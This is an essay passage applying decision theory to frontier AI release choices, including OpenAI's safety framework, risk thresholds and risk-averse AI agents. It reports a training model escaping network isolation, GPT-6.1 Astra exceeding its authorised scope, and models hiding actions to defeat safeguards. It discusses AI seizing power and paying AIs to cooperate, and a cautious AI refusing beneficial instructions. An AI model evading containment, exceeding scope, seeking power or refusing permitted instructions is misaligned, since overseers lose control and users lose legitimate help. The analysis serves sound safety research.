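OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers the system's capabilities, the harm they could lead to, how well the safeguards work, and how much danger other developers' systems already create. The benefits of release aren't on this list. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains, although the board may reverse that decision. OpenAI doesn't restrict what the chief executive may consider, so benefits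 could still affect the outcome. OpenAI also names no theory of rational choice, and its procedure is compatible with several. A person could follow it while maximising expected utility, or while refusing to trade severe harm against any benefit.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

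This exception wouldn't apply before the rival had released anything, because a forecast isn't confirmation, so the company wouldn't be tempted to guess high. Once the rival has released its system, the company may be in the position shown in the last column of the table. Releasing would then triple the total chance of catastrophe from 0.0005 to 0.0015, which looks like a meaningful increase. If the rival's system already carried a 0.05 chance, the same release would raise the total only to about 0.051, though it would add almost the same danger to the public. So if "meaningfully" refers to the proportional increase, the exception is most lenient when the existing danger is greatest.

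It also matters whether the baseline for comparison changes over time. For biological weapons, OpenAI measures how much a system helps compared with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline. When it judges safeguards, its baseline is the danger from systems other developers have already deployed, and this baseline changes with every release. Suppose ten developers each release a system that adds 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe. If each compares its system with the world just before its own release, none sees an increase larger than 0.0001, though together they have added about 0.001.

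### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, in August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its new model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

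OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The 2025 framework didn't forbid the release, because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. A rule that its author can rewrite once it starts to restrict them gives less protection than one fixed in advance. But OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and safeguards are hard to design for abilities that don't exist yet.

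A restricted release is a third option besides Release and Hold. It reduces the danger but also the company's gain. Constantin, for example, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Suppose safeguards reduce the gain from 10 to 8. Under expected utility theory, they are worth having if they cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.001 to below about 0.0006. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², a cut to below about 0.0008 is enough, because a more cautious company will give up the same gain for a smaller reduction in risk. Under the cap, the company can't release unless the safeguards bring the chance down to 0.0001.

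OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

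This decision doesn't show that OpenAI gives catastrophe more weight than expected utility theory does. Suppose waiting six months would reduce the company's gain from 10 to 9 but halve the chance of catastrophe. Waiting would then have an expected utility of about 6.5, compared with 4.99 for releasing at once. Buchak's rule with p² would also favour waiting, and so would a cap. To tell which rule the company used, an outsider would need to know the probabilities it had in mind and how much it expected to lose by waiting.

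OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also relies on four layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others may still prevent harm. If each layer had a 1 in 10 chance of failing and the failures were independent, all four would fail together 1 time in 10,000, which just meets the cap. But suppose there is also a 0.01 probability that the model can defeat every layer in the same way, perhaps because it has learned to hide what it is doing. The chance that all four fail is then about 0.0101, roughly a hundred times as high. Almost all the danger now comes from this shared failure, which testing each layer separately may not reveal.

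Actual failures help with this estimate. On 20 September, a model in training used a badly configured address system to get around its network isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a safety case may no longer show that the decision-maker understands it, because developers have less time for scrutiny and AI systems increasingly write the documents. They propose that the decision-maker prepare a statement of what she understands, what she doesn't, and whether the gaps matter.

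Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's own understanding but didn't carry them out, so it isn't yet clear how well those tests would work. Their proposal gives a person who suspects she has overlooked something a reason to write down the limits of her understanding instead of hiding them in a single probability, but it doesn't determine whether she should release a system.

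### Thresholds for intolerable risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) offers principles for setting them. A threshold can refer to the computing power behind a model, its capabilities, or the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper reports that Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 for thresholds based mainly on likelihood and severity. These come closest to what decision theorists mean by risk, but estimates for rare or new catastrophes can span too wide a range to show whether a system exceeds the threshold, and capabilities are an imperfect substitute for risk.

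One of their principles is to leave a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. Suppose the cap is 0.0001, the company's best estimate is 0.00004, and the true chance could be ten times higher. The company must hold, because 0.0004 exceeds the cap. If further tests left the estimate unchanged but showed that the true chance was at most twice as high, or 0.00008, the company could release. Expected utility theory, applied to the best estimate alone, would give Release the same value before and after the tests.

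A margin of safety therefore rewards a company for learning more, whereas maxmin expected utility could stop a company that knows very little from running a test. But both rules make the decision depend on the pessimistic end of the range. With a margin of safety, the company still has to judge how wrong its estimate could be, which may be as hard as making the estimate.

Raman and colleagues also recommend relating the likelihood of an intolerable outcome to its severity. This principle is compatible with very different attitudes to catastrophe. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths. If she also tolerates a 1 in 10 million chance of a million deaths, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths in both cases, so she weighs deaths in proportion to their number. If she instead tolerates only a 1 in 10 billion chance of a million deaths, she accepts an expected toll of 0.0001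 deaths and is strongly averse to catastrophe in Keeney's sense. Raman and colleagues don't recommend a standard scale of severity or definitive likelihoods, so whoever applies the principle has to choose which attitude to take.

Their definition of intolerable risk is broader than OpenAI's definition of severe harm because it includes large-scale discrimination and unwelcome changes in a society's values. They also criticise a narrow focus on the misuse of advanced capabilities. A slow harm to democratic institutions might never look like a clear break from the past. But it is harder to tell when such a harm has crossed a threshold, and a developer who treats every serious social problem as intolerable will soon have no acceptable options.

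### The expected utility of using an AI system

In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) work within expected utility theory and show how much can depend on whose utilities go into the formula. They begin with the Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco. A study had found that the robotaxis were at fault in accidents 94% less often than human-driven taxis offering a similar service. About a week later, one of them dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another car. California withdrew Cruise's licence, and General Motors later gave up on self-driving taxis. The accident mattered so much because a human driver wouldn't have made that mistake.

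Their main example is a clinic deciding whether its doctors should use AI to read scans for cancer. With made-up but plausible figures, the AI raises the share of cancers the doctors find from 72.5% to 80% and also reduces false alarms. If only the results matter, using the AI raises expected utility from 0.18 to 0.40. But in 1% of cases, the doctor would have found a cancer without the AI and misses it with the AI. Each such case that comes to light brings the clinic an extra loss of 30 units from blame and lawsuits, and they assume that 80% come to light. The clinic gets little credit for cancers found because of the AI, since reviewers seldom investigate a correct diagnosis.

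These effects subtract about 0.25, so the clinic's expected utility is about 0.15 with the AI, less than the 0.18 without it. The clinic should therefore refuse the AI, although its patients would do better with it. If reviews uncovered fewer than about 71% of the misses, the clinic should use the AI, though the lower rate would change nothing for the patients.

The clinic counts its own contribution to harm more heavily than the total, like a developer who considers only the catastrophes that its own system might cause. Blame makes the clinic too cautious about visible mistakes, but when the possible catastrophe is very large, the same method can make a company too bold. Suppose the company's owners can lose only what they have invested, which is 100 units. If they count only their own gains and losses, Release is worth 9.89 to them, and they should accept any chance of catastrophe up to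 1 in 11. The limit was 1 in 501 when the company's utilities included harm to everyone else.

Lehner and Yeo interpret a probability as the relative frequency of an outcome in similar cases. They advise against asking experts for probabilities and prefer data and simulations, because experts tend to be overconfident and to believe they wouldn't have made other people's errors. This advice suits a clinic that reads thousands of scans, but nobody has a record of how often new AI systems cause catastrophes. A developer can measure how often a safeguard fails in tests, but must still judge how a failure would lead to disaster.

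### How cautious an AI agent should be

Once released, an AI agent carries out complicated tasks with little supervision and takes risks of its own, so it needs some attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024), a set of three papers for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is about what that attitude should be.

In one example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Each can try for the fashionable restaurant, with a 50% chance of getting a table, or take a guaranteed table at the mediocre one. Nate takes the chance and Kate doesn't. Expected utility theory implies that both should take it, but an AI that booked Kate's dinners on that basis would keep taking risks she dislikes.

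An AI agent could be a proxy that copies its user's attitude to risk, or a tool whose attitude the developer fixes or tightly limits. People's hypothetical choices don't reliably predict their real ones, and different measures of their attitudes give inconsistent results. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest that sorting users into a few ready-made classes may work better than learning each person's attitude in detail.

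A person's attitude to rare catastrophes is even harder to learn, because two risk functions that treat a coin flip almost alike can treat Release vastly differently. An AI that had learned about Kate's attitude to risk from years of restaurant bookings could hardly tell which function she followed. A catastrophe would also harm many people besides Kate. The proxy model therefore suits choices whose risks fall mainly on the user, but for rare and very large dangers to others, a developer has good reason to set limits that no user can relax.

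*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research group Forethought, proposes a different kind of caution, training AI systems so that extra money or computing power matters less to them the more they have. This is meant to make a system safer if it turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend. Such a system might try to seize power, but if it were cautious enough about its own resources, people could pay it to cooperate instead.

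The proposed utility of a wealth of w dollars is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where a larger α means more caution. Utility never rises above 1, however large w becomes. Suppose α is 0.01 and the system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it almost unlimited wealth and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Rebellion then has an expected utility of about 0.5. If the system is only 51% confident that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. With the same probabilities, a system that valued every dollar equally would demand about 98% of what a successful rebellion would bring it.

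The system still maximizes expected utility and satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It is cautious like Bernoulli's pauper, but equally so at every level of wealth. Buchak used Rabin's theorem to argue that diminishing utility can't explain ordinary human caution, because it would commit people to refusing absurdly good large bets, but this system is designed to refuse such bets.

The same feature makes it hard to persuade the system to be less cautious. With the proposed utility function, a system that refuses each of several independent gambles also refuses them all together, as Samuelson thought his colleague should. Under Buchak's rule, a person can refuse a single coin flip but accept eight as a package. Many copies of an AI that followed her rule might likewise all agree to a gamble that each would refuse on its own.

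The formula can also produce almost a refusal to trade, without giving up continuity. Suppose a system with α at 0.01 has $2,000 and considers a gamble that could lose all of it. However large the prize, the system will refuse unless the chance of losing is below about 1 in 485 million. So a developer who wants an AI to avoid nearly all gambles of a certain kind doesn't need lexical priority.

A more cautious system isn't always safer. In one of the paper's examples, a system can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates if α, its level of risk aversion, is 0.01, but steals if α is above about 0.07. The method also fails if the system thinks it is more likely to succeed in seizing power than to be paid for cooperating. Developers can train the system only on modest gambles, so its caution may not carry over to a real chance of taking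 control. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to very high stakes.

If the system cares about human welfare in the same cautious way, it may refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because following it would slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. It might even try to cause human extinction to prevent something worse, much as Pettigrew's cautious donor supports the Quiet End Foundation. The paper therefore advises developers to combine such caution with obedience to instructions and rules, not with the unrestricted pursuit of welfare.

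Payment may help here too, because the system could use its money to make a catastrophe slightly less bad. To a very cautious system, that is almost as good as preventing the catastrophe. If s is the probability that it could still receive and spend its payment in a catastrophe, it will obey instructions that multiply the chance of catastrophe by up to about 1/(1 − s). Because of the rival, the chance of catastrophe is 0.0005 even if the company holds the release. Releasing doubles that to 0.001, so the system would help with the release if s is above 0.5. If holding were perfectly safe, the system would refuse unless it was certain it could spend the money in a catastrophe.
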